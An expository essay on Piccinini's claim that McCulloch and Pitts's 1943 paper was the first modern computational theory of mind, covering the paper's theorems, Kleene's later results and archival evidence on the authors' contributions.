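# Gualtiero Piccinini's history of McCulloch and Pitts and the first computational theory of mind

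## Piccinini's claim and the ideas behind it

In December 1943 the American neurophysiologist and psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*. They treated nerve cells as simple on-off devices, showed how networks of them could carry out operations of logic, and took this as an explanation of thinking. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks the paper contains the first modern computational theory of mind and brain. He thinks writers on neural networks, who often cite it as the starting point of their field, admire it for the wrong reason.

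Piccinini is a philosopher of mind and computation who holds a chair at the University of Missouri in Columbia. He argued for his claim in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (2004), an article in the journal *Synthese* that grew out of the historical half of his Pittsburgh dissertation, *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain* (2003).

### Neurons, propositions and Turing machines

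A neuron, or nerve cell, has a body and a long fibre, the axon, whose endings meet the bodies of other neurons at junctions called synapses. A signal that arrives at a synapse either pushes the receiving neuron towards firing (excitation) or holds it back (inhibition). Every neuron has a threshold, the amount of excitation it needs before it fires. According to the all-or-none law, a neuron sends no impulse below its threshold and a full impulse down its axon above it, and extra excitation does not make the impulse bigger.

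McCulloch and Pitts began with the physiology of their day. Impulses add up only if they reach a neuron within, at most, a quarter of a millisecond of each other. The neuron then takes more than half a millisecond to produce its own impulse. Nobody had seen excitation through a single synapse fire a neuron, so several neighbouring synapses had to act together. A cell that has two possible states, and changes state only when the right combination of inputs arrives at the right moment, is close to a logical device.

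The logic in question is the logic of propositions, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "neuron 1 fired". Connectives build longer propositions out of shorter ones. A conjunction (A and B) is true only when both parts are true, a disjunction (A or B) when at least one is, and a negation (not A) when A is false. If a neuron needs two excitatory impulses to fire, and neurons 1 and 2 each have one excitatory synapse on it, it fires just when both of them fired a moment earlier, which is conjunction. If they each have two excitatory synapses on it, it fires when at least one of them fired, which is disjunction. If neuron 1 has two excitatory synapses on it and neuron 2 is inhibitory, it fires when neuron 1 fired and neuron 2 did not.

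The other idea came from mathematics. Long multiplication is a finite list of unambiguous instructions that anyone can follow without insight or guesswork, and it gives the right answer for any pair of numbers. Mathematicians called such a method an effective procedure, or algorithm, but before the 1930s they had no exact definition of one. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing supplied an exact model in the form of an imaginary machine.

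A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length, each square of which holds one symbol or a blank. A device sits over one square at a time and is in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step, the symbol on the square and the current state determine what the device does: it writes a symbol, or moves one square to the left or right, and it enters its next state. A finite table of instructions, each of the form "in state 3, reading a 1, write a 0 and go to state 5", describes the whole machine. Turing showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine whose table is written on their tape in code. He also proved that no Turing machine can answer certain well-defined questions in every case, such as whether a given formula of elementary logic is a theorem.

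The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that any calculation a person can do by an effective procedure can also be done by some Turing machine. The American logician Alonzo Church proposed an equivalent thesis at about the same time as Turing. On the standard view, nobody can prove the thesis rigorously, because the notion of an effective procedure is informal while that of a Turing machine is formal, but Piccinini reports that mathematicians and computer scientists find the evidence for it overwhelming. The thesis is about following rules, as a clerk does with pencil and paper, and it leaves open whether seeing, remembering or the firing of neurons is computation.

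Computationalism is the view that the brain performs computations and that these explain mental activity. Piccinini describes it as extending an older idea, that reasoning is a form of computation, to all cognitive processes or even all neural ones. Its supporters mean very different things by it. Some compare the brain to the hardware of a desktop computer running programs, some compare it to a collection of networks that each compute their own function, and others look for the computations in the dendrites, the branches of single neurons. Piccinini wrote the history partly to trace these views back to a common source and see why they diverged.

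### Four contributions and two moves

He starts by taking a credit away. By 1943 a lively community of biophysicists, centred on Nicolas Rashevsky at the University of Chicago, was already doing mathematical work on networks of neurons, and Pitts belonged to it. The error is durable: the reference site History of Information still describes the McCulloch–Pitts neuron as the first mathematical model of a neural network. Nor was the ambition to explain the mind new, since Rashevsky had offered possible neural mechanisms even for rational thinking. The novelty, for Piccinini, lay in using logic and Turing's notion of computation to do the explaining. He credits the 1943 paper with:

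- a formalism whose refinement and generalization led to the finite automaton, a computing device with a fixed, finite number of states and no external memory;
- a technique that inspired logic design, the part of computer design that builds circuits from elements computing simple logical functions;
- the first use of computation to address the mind–body problem, the question of how ideas and intentions relate to matter and energy;
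- the first modern computational theory of mind and brain.

Piccinini's claims about finite automata and logic design concern later influence, and they covered familiar ground. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)Logical Circuits*, had already noted that historians described McCulloch and Pitts's work as integral to the design of digital computers and automata. His claims about the mind–body problem and the first modern computational theory of mind are claims of priority, and the argument of his article depends on them. These two claims are hard to separate because the solution McCulloch and Pitts offered to the mind–body problem was their computational theory.

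According to Piccinini, that theory rests on two moves. First, McCulloch and Pitts simplified and idealized what physiologists knew about networks of neurons so that they could map inferences between propositions onto patterns of firing, and vice versa. Second, they assumed that each individual firing has a propositional content, which can be true or false of the world, and that these contents directly explain mental processes. They wrote that the response of a neuron is "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus". On this view, a neuron's firing means that the input it needed has arrived.

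Piccinini doesn't expect either move to find supporters today, at least in its 1943 form. He also suspects that McCulloch and Pitts thought the idealization justified the assignment of content, which he calls "dubious at best". Being able to describe a device with a proposition doesn't show that the device has thoughts about anything. For example, if two switches are wired in series with a lamp, the sentence "the lamp is lit if and only if switch A is closed and switch B is closed" describes the circuit perfectly, but it doesn't follow that the lamp has beliefs about the switches. McCulloch and Pitts go from description to content without justifying the step. Early in the paper, they write that the all-or-none law ensures that a neuron's activity "may be represented as a proposition", which is a remark about notation. In the closing pages, which Piccinini quotes at length, they call the same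 activity "inherently propositional" and infer that all mental events are about something.

The assumption about content, however weak, makes this a theory of mind. In a later post, *Did McCulloch and Pitts 1943 Offer a Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini answers a critic who had objected that McCulloch and Pitts, because they were studying the brain, must have been offering only a theory of neural activity, like Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. The objection would be fair if McCulloch and Pitts had only described an idealized neuron, but they also identified the firing of one neuron with the smallest possible mental event, which McCulloch called a "psychon". Nothing in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations corresponds to that.

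### How much hangs on "modern"

Piccinini counts a theory as computational in the modern sense if it uses Turing's mathematical notion of computation. Looser comparisons between thinking and calculating do not qualify. Without this restriction, his claim that McCulloch and Pitts's theory was the first would be false.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) identified thought and reasoning with computation, by which he meant addition and subtraction. In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini (2023) claim that nobody before 1943 clearly took human reasoning to be mechanical in the way a Turing machine is, with the possible exception of Hobbes. So on a broad reading of "computational theory", Hobbes had one about three centuries before McCulloch and Pitts.

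There is a decent case for the narrow reading, though. In *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, Piccinini lists what the mathematics of the 1930s added: a formal account of algorithmic procedures, a persuasive argument that the account is adequate, universal machines, and a proof that many functions cannot be computed by any algorithm. Hobbes had none of these. The proof probably matters most, because it means that saying a brain computes in Turing's sense rules out some functions, whereas saying that reasoning is reckoning rules out very little.

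Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist, is harder to rule out. He published his own theory of mind and brain in 1943, and Piccinini sets it aside in a single sentence because Craik appealed to computation only informally. Only the definition separates the two theories, since both were published in the same year. A reader who cares more about who first proposed that the brain works by some kind of calculation than about which notion of calculation they had in mind could reasonably put Craik level with McCulloch and Pitts.

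Many people credit Turing himself with the first computational theory of mind, and Piccinini names the philosopher Jerry Fodor as one of them. In his dissertation, Piccinini complained of a "genius-centered history" that lists Hobbes, Leibniz and Babbage and usually culminates in Turing. The best argument for Turing is that his 1936 paper contains some psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that he defended his machines by citing limits on human perception and cognition, and argued that a machine could replicate any symbolic procedure a person can carry out. But this concerns the results a person can reach by following rules. As Colombo and Piccinini point out, even if a Turing machine can mimic reasoning, it doesn't follow that people reason the way the machine operates. Piccinini thinks readers began to find computationalism in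 the 1936 paper only after McCulloch and Pitts had made the idea familiar.

Turing wrote about the brain later, and his view changed. In a talk he gave to the London Mathematical Society in 1947, he treated the brain, by implication, as a kind of digital computer. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* chronology, this was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In the 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", he wrote that brains were probably "continuous controlling machines", which work on smoothly varying quantities, though he added that they closely resemble much discrete machinery. In 1950 he wrote that "the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine". He compared it to a differential analyzer, a machine that solves equations by integrating continuous functions, but did not quite call the brain an analog computer.

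Piccinini gives three reasons for denying Turing the credit: these remarks postdate 1943, Turing made them in passing without trying to justify them, and he never developed a computational theory of thinking. He adds that Turing knew of McCulloch and Pitts's theory, at least through a 1945 report by the mathematician John von Neumann. The dates alone are decisive. The claim that Turing's remarks were made in passing is more debatable, at least for 1948, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science refers readers to "Intelligent Machinery" for computing in neural networks. Turing's shift from digital to continuous also took him away from the notion of computation that Piccinini's definition requires. Piccinini has arguably moved away from it too, since he now holds that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a distinct kind. He uses "modern" as a historical label, not as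 a test of which theory is true.

By Piccinini's own definition, the 1943 paper counts as modern only because of one short passage that brings in Turing's notion of computation. The paper uses logic throughout, but Piccinini acknowledges that McCulloch and Pitts mention computation nowhere else. He calls the passage the first known published link between the mathematical theory of computation and brain theory. In 1948 McCulloch said that he and Pitts had thought of themselves as "treating the brain as a Turing machine", which suggests the passage was not an afterthought, though he was speaking five years after the paper appeared.

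Colombo and Piccinini's later wording is more modest, perhaps for this reason. They call McCulloch and Pitts the first to explicitly link Turing machines to the study of the mind. That claim is easier to check, and a single passage is enough to support it. In *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, Bruno Olshausen and Christopher Hillar allow that Turing and others had earlier speculated about mental processes as computation, and they credit McCulloch and Pitts with the first computational theory rooted in neurons. This conflicts with Piccinini's view that Turing's 1936 analysis of human calculation is the only plausible earlier text, but both accounts put McCulloch and Pitts first.

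Current reference works mostly agree with Piccinini on the main point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits McCulloch and Pitts with first suggesting that something like a Turing machine might be a good model for the mind, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam with bringing the idea into philosophy in 1967. Its entry *Alan Turing* credits Turing with a different thesis, that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain, and traces the programme of artificial intelligence to it. One can hold that thesis without believing that brains compute, and confusing the two probably explains some of the misplaced credit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats Hobbes as a precursor and credits Turing with the formal account of computation and McCulloch and Pitts with applying it to networks of neurons. It also recommends Colombo and Piccinini's book as further reading, so its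 agreement is not wholly independent evidence.

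## What the 1943 paper proved and what it only asserted

The paper's single passage on Turing machines comes after ten theorems about nets of idealized neurons. The theorems about nets without closed loops have held up. The paper does not prove its claims about Turing machines, and later writers often credit it with a stronger claim that McCulloch and Pitts denied.

### Five assumptions and a clock

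McCulloch and Pitts made five physical assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires fully or stays silent.
2. It fires only if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same moment. This number depends neither on what the neuron did earlier nor on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
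5. The structure of the net does not change.

These assumptions make up the idealization that Piccinini counts as the first of McCulloch and Pitts's two moves. According to Piccinini, they admitted that the assumptions about inhibition and fixed structure were false of the nervous system. He is right about structure, since they describe learning as a permanent alteration of the net. They were more careful about inhibition, writing that experiments had not yet shown whether it blocks a neuron completely or only makes it harder to fire. They did know that the fixed threshold was false. In their opening pages, they describe how a neuron cannot fire at all just after an impulse, recovers quickly, sometimes overshoots its normal excitability, and then drops below it for a while.

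Their defence was that such differences are immaterial to what nets can do. They called two assumptions equivalent if, for every net that obeys one, some net that obeys the other gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. Four theorems then exchange physiological complications for extra wiring:

- Theorem IV: inhibition that only raises the threshold is equivalent to inhibition that blocks firing. To imitate a complete block with the weaker kind, one gives each inhibitory axon so many synapses that no excitation can overcome them.
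- Theorem V: a threshold that rises for a while after the neuron fires ("extinction") is equivalent to a fixed threshold plus inhibition. Loops of different lengths run from the neuron back to itself and inhibit it at the right moments.
- Theorem VI: impulses that add up although they arrive at different times are replaceable by impulses that arrive together. Chains of extra neurons hold back the early ones.
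- Theorem VII: synapses that change with experience are replaceable by loops.

Theorem VII amounts to a small model of conditioning. Suppose neuron 2 can always fire neuron 3, but neuron 1 can do so only after neurons 1 and 2 have once fired together. The theorem replaces the change in a synapse with a loop. The joint firing starts an impulse circulating in the loop, and neuron 1 can fire neuron 3 as long as the impulse circulates. McCulloch and Pitts did not think that brains learn this way: "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They pointed out that learning survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. These would presumably erase a memory that consisted of circulating impulses.

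In his 1977 *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, the computer scientist Manuel Blum concluded, as McCulloch himself liked to, that the intelligence of the system lies in the circuitry and not in the neuron. The theorems support this as a claim about which behaviours are possible. They don't help identify which circuit a given brain uses, since by design many different nets do the same job.

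None of the four theorems justifies the common clock. The assumption about synaptic delay is not enough to synchronize neurons, because two neurons with equal delays could still fire half a delay apart. The paper introduces the clock through its notation, in which N₁(t) means that neuron 1 fires t synaptic delays after a starting moment, where t is a whole number. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the American logician Stephen Kleene made it a separate assumption that all neurons can fire only at the same moments.

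Without the clock, logic would be of little use here. Rashevsky's group measured nervous activity by the frequency of impulses, which varies smoothly, so they used differential and integral equations. With a clock, the theory only has to describe a net at each step, by listing which neurons are firing. That list determines which of the neurons that receive synapses will fire at the next step. Each neuron either fires or doesn't, so the rule for each of these neurons can be written as a truth table, which propositional logic can handle. Pitts had made a similar timing assumption in his earlier work with Rashevsky's group, but he used it in continuous mathematics.

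### From net to formula and back

McCulloch and Pitts set out to calculate what any given net will do, and to find a net that behaves in a specified way, when such a net exists. They solved both problems for nets without loops, using four building blocks. Three are the synapse arrangements already described, for disjunction (OR), conjunction (AND) and "neuron 1 but not neuron 2" (AND-NOT). The fourth is a delay, in which a neuron fires at step t if another fired at step t−1.

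Theorem I states that the firing of any neuron in a net without loops can be described by a formula that mentions only input neurons at definite past times. The proof starts from the neuron's firing condition, which is that at the previous step none of its inhibitory inputs fired and enough of its excitatory inputs did. If the condition mentions a neuron that isn't an input to the net, one replaces that neuron by its own firing condition, one step further back. Because the net has no loops, this substitution eventually stops, with only input neurons left. Theorem II states the converse, that any formula built from the four operations can be realized by a net. One assembles the net from the formula's innermost brackets outward, adding delays where signals would otherwise arrive at different times.

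AND-NOT is the only block that uses inhibition. Without it, extra input could never turn a neuron off. Blum considers this one of the insights of the mathematics, and he recalls neurophysiologists objecting at the time that nobody had evidence of inhibition in the cortex.

No loop-free net can compute plain NOT. By Theorem III, a formula built with any of the usual connectives has a loop-free net only if the formula is false when all the firings it mentions are absent. "Neuron 1 did not fire" and "neurons 1 and 2 did not both fire" both fail this test. The restriction exists because a neuron with no excitation stays silent or, as Kleene put it, firing "can only be propagated but not originated".

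Piccinini writes that the technique for nets without circles allows the design of circuits that compute "any desired Boolean function", meaning any rule that takes yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. This needs qualifying, because Theorem III excludes the functions that give "yes" when every input is "no", which are exactly half of all Boolean functions. With two inputs, for example, nets without circles can compute eight of the sixteen functions. Kleene's remedy was to add a neuron that is always active or to let silence count as the signal. With a permanently active input, Piccinini's phrase is correct.

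### The heat illusion

McCulloch and Pitts gave one worked example. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, they wrote, the person feels only cold, "with no preliminary warmth, however transient". They let neuron 1 be a heat receptor and neuron 2 a cold receptor, and they assumed two further neurons whose activity "implies a sensation", neuron 3 for heat and neuron 4 for cold. Their formulas are:

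- N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t−1), or N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2);
- N₄(t) if and only if N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1).

The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then stopped. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at each of the last two steps. Both formulas satisfy the condition in Theorem III. The net needs two intermediate neurons, one that delays the cold signal by a step and one that detects that the signal has stopped.

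The table follows from putting a short and a longer cold stimulus into these formulas, with the heat receptor silent throughout.

| Step | One firing: receptor (N₂) | Cold felt (N₄) | Heat felt (N₃) | Two firings: receptor (N₂) | Cold felt (N₄) | Heat felt (N₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fires | – | – | fires | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | – | fires | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | fires | – |
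| 4 | – | – | fires | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | – | fires |

The short stimulus produces heat and no cold, as it should. The longer one produces cold with no heat beforehand, but then a pulse of heat at step 5, which McCulloch and Pitts do not mention. The pulse occurs because the clause "N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)" detects the end of a cold stimulus of any length. If the receptor fires at steps 1 to n, with n at least 2, the cold neuron fires from step 3 to step n+1 and the heat neuron fires once at step n+3. So the printed formula does not quite give the behaviour they described, in which the longer stimulus produces only cold.

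The slip does not undermine the theory. Adding "and not N₂(t−4)" to that clause restricts it to a single isolated firing, and the longer formula still has a net by Theorem III. McCulloch and Pitts also did not present the net as the actual mechanism of the illusion. They said other assumptions about the receptors would give other nets with the same result, and they used the example to argue that the match between perception and the world depends on the wiring between them.

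### Nets with loops

A net without loops can respond only to the recent past, because an impulse leaves it after passing through, at most, its longest chain of neurons. Kleene later calculated that if memory worked this way, the net would need chains of more than a trillion neurons for something that happened at age ten to affect behaviour at sixty. Loops remove the limit. If a neuron fires whenever it receives an impulse from itself or from neuron N, one firing of N keeps it active from then on, so its activity means that N has fired at some time. If the neuron instead needs impulses from both itself and N, and starts out active, it stays active only as long as N fires at every step.

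The formulas for nets with loops need the phrases "at some past time" and "at every past time". Theorem VIII gives a general formula for their behaviour. Theorem IX states exactly which behaviours such nets can have, and Theorem X gives a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. McCulloch and Pitts conceded that lack of space had made the argument very sketchy and promised to expand it in a later publication.

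Piccinini calls this part "almost impenetrable", says it contains some errors, and reports that every commentator has complained of its obscurity, starting with the logician Frederic Fitch, who reviewed the paper in 1944. Fitch also objected to the title, because a logical calculus needs rules for deriving formulas from other formulas, and McCulloch and Pitts gave only rules for writing formulas and matching them to nets.

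Kleene also found this part obscure and proceeded independently. He gave an apparent counterexample, a net in which one neuron fires only if two particular neurons were both active at the start. One of the formulas, as he read it, allowed the condition to mention only one such neuron. He added the qualification "if we understand the formula correctly", and was probably right to do so. McCulloch and Pitts introduced that formula as a "less exact" version of the one before it, and the exact version seems to include the starting state of all the neurons in the cyclic set. The mistake may therefore be in the less exact formula rather than in Theorem VIII.

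### The passage on computation

Immediately after Theorem X, McCulloch and Pitts list several results they call "easily shown". They state these results in terms of computable numbers, which Turing defined in 1936 as the numbers whose digits a machine can write out.

McCulloch and Pitts begin with a net that has a tape, scanners to read it, and output neurons to make the necessary movements. They say such a net can compute all the numbers a Turing machine can, and no others. This is plausible enough, since the net replaces the machine's finite table of instructions and the tape stays the same. The next clause, that nets with circles "can be computed by such a net", is odd. It may mean that a net with a tape can calculate what a net with loops will do, or it may be a printing error, since the words nearly repeat the clause before. Without the tape and scanners, they say, nets with circles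 can compute some of the numbers a Turing machine can, "but no others, and not all of them".

McCulloch and Pitts conclude that their result gives a "psychological justification" of Turing's definition of computability, because an organism can compute a number if and only if the number is computable in Turing's sense. They assume that brains have the same limits as their nets. The conclusion also depends on giving the nets a tape, since they had just said that nets without one cannot compute every number a Turing machine can. They also list "Kleene's primitive recursiveness" as equivalent to Turing's definition, but it is narrower, because some functions that Turing machines can compute are not primitive recursive.

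McCulloch and Pitts proved none of this, and they did not define what it is for a net to compute a number. The paper still gained a reputation for having proved that neural nets can compute anything. Piccinini's example comes from the neuroscientists Koch and Segev, who wrote in *The role of single neurons in information processing* (2000) that McCulloch and Pitts proved that enough of these units, suitably wired, "are capable of universal computation". Piccinini objects that McCulloch and Pitts proved no such thing and that their nets are weaker than Turing machines. He is right on both points, but Koch and Segev also say that a net can perform any computation a digital computer can, which is defensible if the computer has a fixed amount of memory.

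McCulloch was partly to blame. In October 1948 he wrote to a colleague named Schouten, without mentioning the tape, that the paper "shows that such nets can compute any computable number".

### What Kleene proved

Kleene made the vague question of what nets compute exact by asking which events a net can respond to by firing a particular neuron. An event here is any property of the inputs so far, such as "neuron N has fired an odd number of times".

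Kleene's answer was the class he named regular events. These are built from events that concern a fixed number of steps, combined in three ways: one event or another occurs, one occurs immediately after another, or one repeats any number of times after another. Kleene proved that for every regular event there is a net that responds to it, provided one may choose which neurons are active at the start. He also proved the converse for a much wider class of devices, by showing that every event a finite automaton can register is regular. He defined a finite automaton as finitely many cells, each with finitely many states, in which the state of each inner cell depends only on the states of all the cells one step earlier. McCulloch–Pitts nets can therefore do whatever any finite automaton can. Kleene's examples of cells include neurons with changeable synapses, so his theorems also cover the substitution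 that McCulloch and Pitts made in Theorem VII.

Kleene pointed out that a Turing machine is not a finite automaton, because nothing fixes in advance how much tape it will use. A net of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ states, since each neuron is either firing or silent. Suppose such a net had to check whether a run of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. After reading the opening brackets, it would have to be in a different state for each possible number of them. A net of ten neurons has at most 1,024 states, so at least two of the numbers from 0 to 1,024 leave it in the same state. If the closing brackets then match one of those two numbers, the net gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. A bigger net fails in the same way on longer sequences. A Turing machine can handle any length because it can keep a tally on as much tape as it needs.

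McCulloch and Pitts were right that nets without a tape fall short of Turing machines, but it was Kleene who made the claim exact and proved it. The popular belief that the nets match Turing machines probably comes partly from mistaking the fact that some net can check brackets nested up to any given depth for the false claim that a single net can check brackets of every depth.

Piccinini's statement that McCulloch and Pitts "did not prove any results about what their nets could compute" is too strong. Theorems I to III establish exactly which formulas nets without loops can realize. If a circuit that realizes a Boolean function computes it, as Piccinini says later in the article, these are results about what nets compute. He thinks the proof of Theorem II is not quite a proper induction, but he considers this unimportant, and Kleene proved the corresponding results again, crediting McCulloch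 and Pitts. Piccinini's statement is true of computation in Turing's sense, on which his claim for their priority depends, because McCulloch and Pitts asserted a connection between brains and Turing machines without proving it.

The theorems also do not support the assumption that firings have content. Neuron 3 in the heat example stands for a sensation only because McCulloch and Pitts assumed that it does. They wrote that "one of us" had come to see a neuron's response as equivalent to a proposition many years earlier, through considerations they called "impertinent to this argument." A reader cannot tell from the paper what those considerations were, or which of the two men brought in Turing.

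## What letters and memoirs show about the theory's origins

Piccinini uses McCulloch's letters and autobiographical essays to identify him as the source of the "considerations." He infers from them that McCulloch also brought logic and computation to the joint project. Piccinini has good evidence about the logic but much less about Turing.

### The witnesses

Piccinini worked mainly from McCulloch's papers at the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia and those of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician Pitts went to work with in late 1943. The most useful are letters McCulloch wrote in 1942 and 1943, while he and Pitts were developing the theory. For the 1920s and early 1930s, Piccinini relies mostly on essays McCulloch published from 1961 onwards, the last of which appeared in 1974, five years after his death. He warns that McCulloch contradicted himself about dates. A biographical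 sketch from about 1948 dates his attempt at a logic of verbs to around 1929, but according to the essays he gave it up in 1923.

There is even less evidence about Pitts. The historian Lily Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, writes that he "left no paper trail" and destroyed much of his work in the late 1950s. The quoted phrase is slightly too strong, since Piccinini cites a letter Pitts sent McCulloch from hospital in April 1969. But Piccinini also searched the papers of the logician Rudolf Carnap, who had taught Pitts in Chicago, and found nothing about Pitts.

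Most of what historians report about the young Pitts comes from his friend Jerome Lettvin. Lettvin was a medical student when he and Pitts moved in with the McCulloch family, and he published his recollections more than forty years later. The recollections vary in detail. In one version, the twelve-year-old Pitts spent a week in a public library reading *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's three-volume attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and in another he spent three days.

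In his dissertation, Piccinini wrote that Lettvin seemed to be the most reliable source on Pitts. By 2004 he was warier, and he disputes three of Lettvin's statements about the 1943 paper:

- Lettvin wrote that neither man knew of Turing's paper at the time. This is false, because they refer to Turing machines in their text.
- Lettvin wrote that the physiologist David Lloyd's demonstration of direct excitation and inhibition between single neurons, in 1939–41, led them to think of neurons as logical gates. They did not cite Lloyd, and Lettvin himself once told the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa that Lloyd's work had "nothing" to do with their paper.
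- Lettvin wrote that McCulloch had not applied Boolean logic to the brain before he worked with Pitts. Piccinini finds this hard to believe, since McCulloch consistently said otherwise and Lettvin met him only around 1940.

The last point sets one man's memory against another's, but two pieces of evidence from 1943 favour McCulloch. Around February of that year, he told Ralph Lillie, a physiologist at the University of Chicago, that he had been using the notation of *Principia Mathematica* to keep track of nets before his discussions with logically minded colleagues at Yale. He left Yale in 1941, before he met Pitts. Pitts also put his name to a paper stating that "one of us" had recorded the behaviour of nets in logical notation after an idea that came to him "many years ago".

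### From psychons to firings

McCulloch liked to say that his life's work began in 1917, when he told a teacher at Haverford College that he wanted to know what a number is and what a man must be to know one. He thought Whitehead and Russell had answered the first question, so he turned to the second. He studied philosophy and psychology, tried to construct a logic of verbs, and then went to medical school to learn how brains work.

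By his own account, McCulloch devised the psychon, his term for the smallest mental event, as a medical student in the mid-1920s. It was to have four properties. A psychon either happens or does not. It happens only if its cause has happened, so its occurrence implies the cause. It "proposes" to later psychons that its cause has happened. Psychons combine into the equivalents of more complicated propositions about their causes. If one psychon occurs only after a flash and another only after a bang, a third that requires both would be equivalent to "there was a flash and a bang".

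Piccinini knows of no record of this work except a few passages in the late essays. The four properties fit the 1943 nets so well that McCulloch may have tidied up his early ideas in hindsight. He could have been looking for mental atoms in the 1920s without yet having defined them by these properties.

In 1929 it occurred to McCulloch that the all-or-none impulses of neurons might be his psychons. Excitation and inhibition would then serve as logical operations. The date is plausible, because the British physiologist Edgar Adrian had begun publishing recordings from nerve fibres in 1926. Piccinini reports that newspapers in London and New York covered Adrian's work, which came to be seen as the definitive demonstration of the all-or-none law.

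McCulloch struggled for more than a decade to account for closed loops of neurons. As an intern at Bellevue Hospital in New York, he had suspected that impulses circulating in a loop caused Parkinson's tremor, and he and a colleague wondered whether something similar caused epilepsy. After the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie proposed in 1930 that such loops explain memory, McCulloch came to see them as part of normal brain function too. But his logic traced each firing back to earlier firings, so an event in a loop seemed to be its own ancestor, which made no sense to him.

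From 1934 McCulloch worked at Yale with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne. They applied strychnine to one area of a monkey's cortex, which made the neurons there fire, and recorded which other areas responded. McCulloch later said this work had proved to him that brains "compute thoughts the way computing machines calculate numbers." Piccinini rightly calls this an overstatement. The experiments showed that activity in one area reached particular other areas, sometimes in one direction only, but many things besides logical devices could be wired like that.

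At Yale, McCulloch also had logicians to talk to. He heard Frederic Fitch lecture on the theory of deduction in *Principia Mathematica* and urged Fitch to work on the logic of neural nets. In his 1944 review of McCulloch and Pitts's paper, Fitch complained that it did not contain a logical calculus.

### Rashevsky, Householder and Pitts

When McCulloch moved to Chicago in September 1941, Nicolas Rashevsky's group had been studying nerve networks mathematically for several years. Rashevsky, a physicist born in Ukraine, wanted a mathematical biology that would relate to experimental biology as theoretical physics does to experimental physics. He argued that one should start with a system simpler than anything in nature, as physicists had when they treated gas molecules as billiard balls, and refine it later. Abraham repeats a story in which a physiologist finds only a desk and a pencil in Rashevsky's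 office and asks where his apparatus is, and Rashevsky replies that he is a mathematical biologist.

Rashevsky accepted the all-or-none law and reasoned that, since every impulse in a fibre is the same size, what matters is how often the fibre fires. McCulloch, by contrast, took the single impulse as his unit. In Rashevsky's theory, incoming fibres have an excitatory effect, *e*, and an inhibitory effect, *i*, which together determine how strongly they excite the next fibre and so how often it fires. He proposed different arrangements of fibres as mechanisms for conditioned reflexes and for judging which of two things is larger.

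His collaborator Alston Householder looked for general laws that would hold for any network. He assumed that a fibre under constant stimulation settles into steady activity that is a linear function of its input, and worked out which steady states are possible in networks with closed loops. Pitts generalized this analysis in three papers of 1942–43. He assumed that the time an impulse takes to pass along a fibre, including the delay at the synapse, is the same for every fibre in a circuit, and used it as his unit of time.

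Suppose a fibre's activity is half its total input, and its input is a constant stimulus S plus its own activity one step earlier. Activity equal to S is an equilibrium, because half of (S + S) is S. Pitts called finding such equilibria the static problem. His dynamic problem was whether the network returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance. In this example it does, since activity starting from rest is S/2, then 3S/4, then 7S/8, and so on towards S. If the fibre doubled its input instead of halving it, the activity would grow without limit.

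Pitts also posed an "inverse network problem", which was to construct a network that produces a given pattern of activity over time, if one exists. He solved a special case. The two problems of the 1943 paper, calculating what a net does and finding a net that behaves as desired, closely resemble the questions that Householder and Pitts had already asked about continuous quantities.

The unit step also removes McCulloch's puzzle about ancestry. If a single impulse travels round a loop of three neurons, one of them fires at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on. Each firing is a separate event caused by the one before, so none is its own ancestor. The remaining difficulty is to describe such activity in a formula when it may have started at any time. McCulloch said that Pitts did most of this work, with techniques McCulloch did not understand. *Walter Pitts and "A Logical Calculus"* (2008) discusses McCulloch's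 remark that Pitts contributed a knowledge of "modular mathematics". This probably means the arithmetic of remainders, which suits loops because the neuron in the example fires whenever the step number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Kay uses the phrase more broadly, for topology, group theory and logic as well.

### Who contributed what

Piccinini concludes that the use of logic and computation to model the brain was probably McCulloch's contribution and that Pitts did the difficult technical work. His main argument is that neither Pitts nor anyone else in Rashevsky's group described nerve networks in logical or computational language before McCulloch arrived. Lettvin, however, recalled that Pitts had come to see the brain as a "logical machine" independently of McCulloch. Piccinini repeated this without objection in his dissertation, but in 2004 he pointed out that nothing else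 confirms it.

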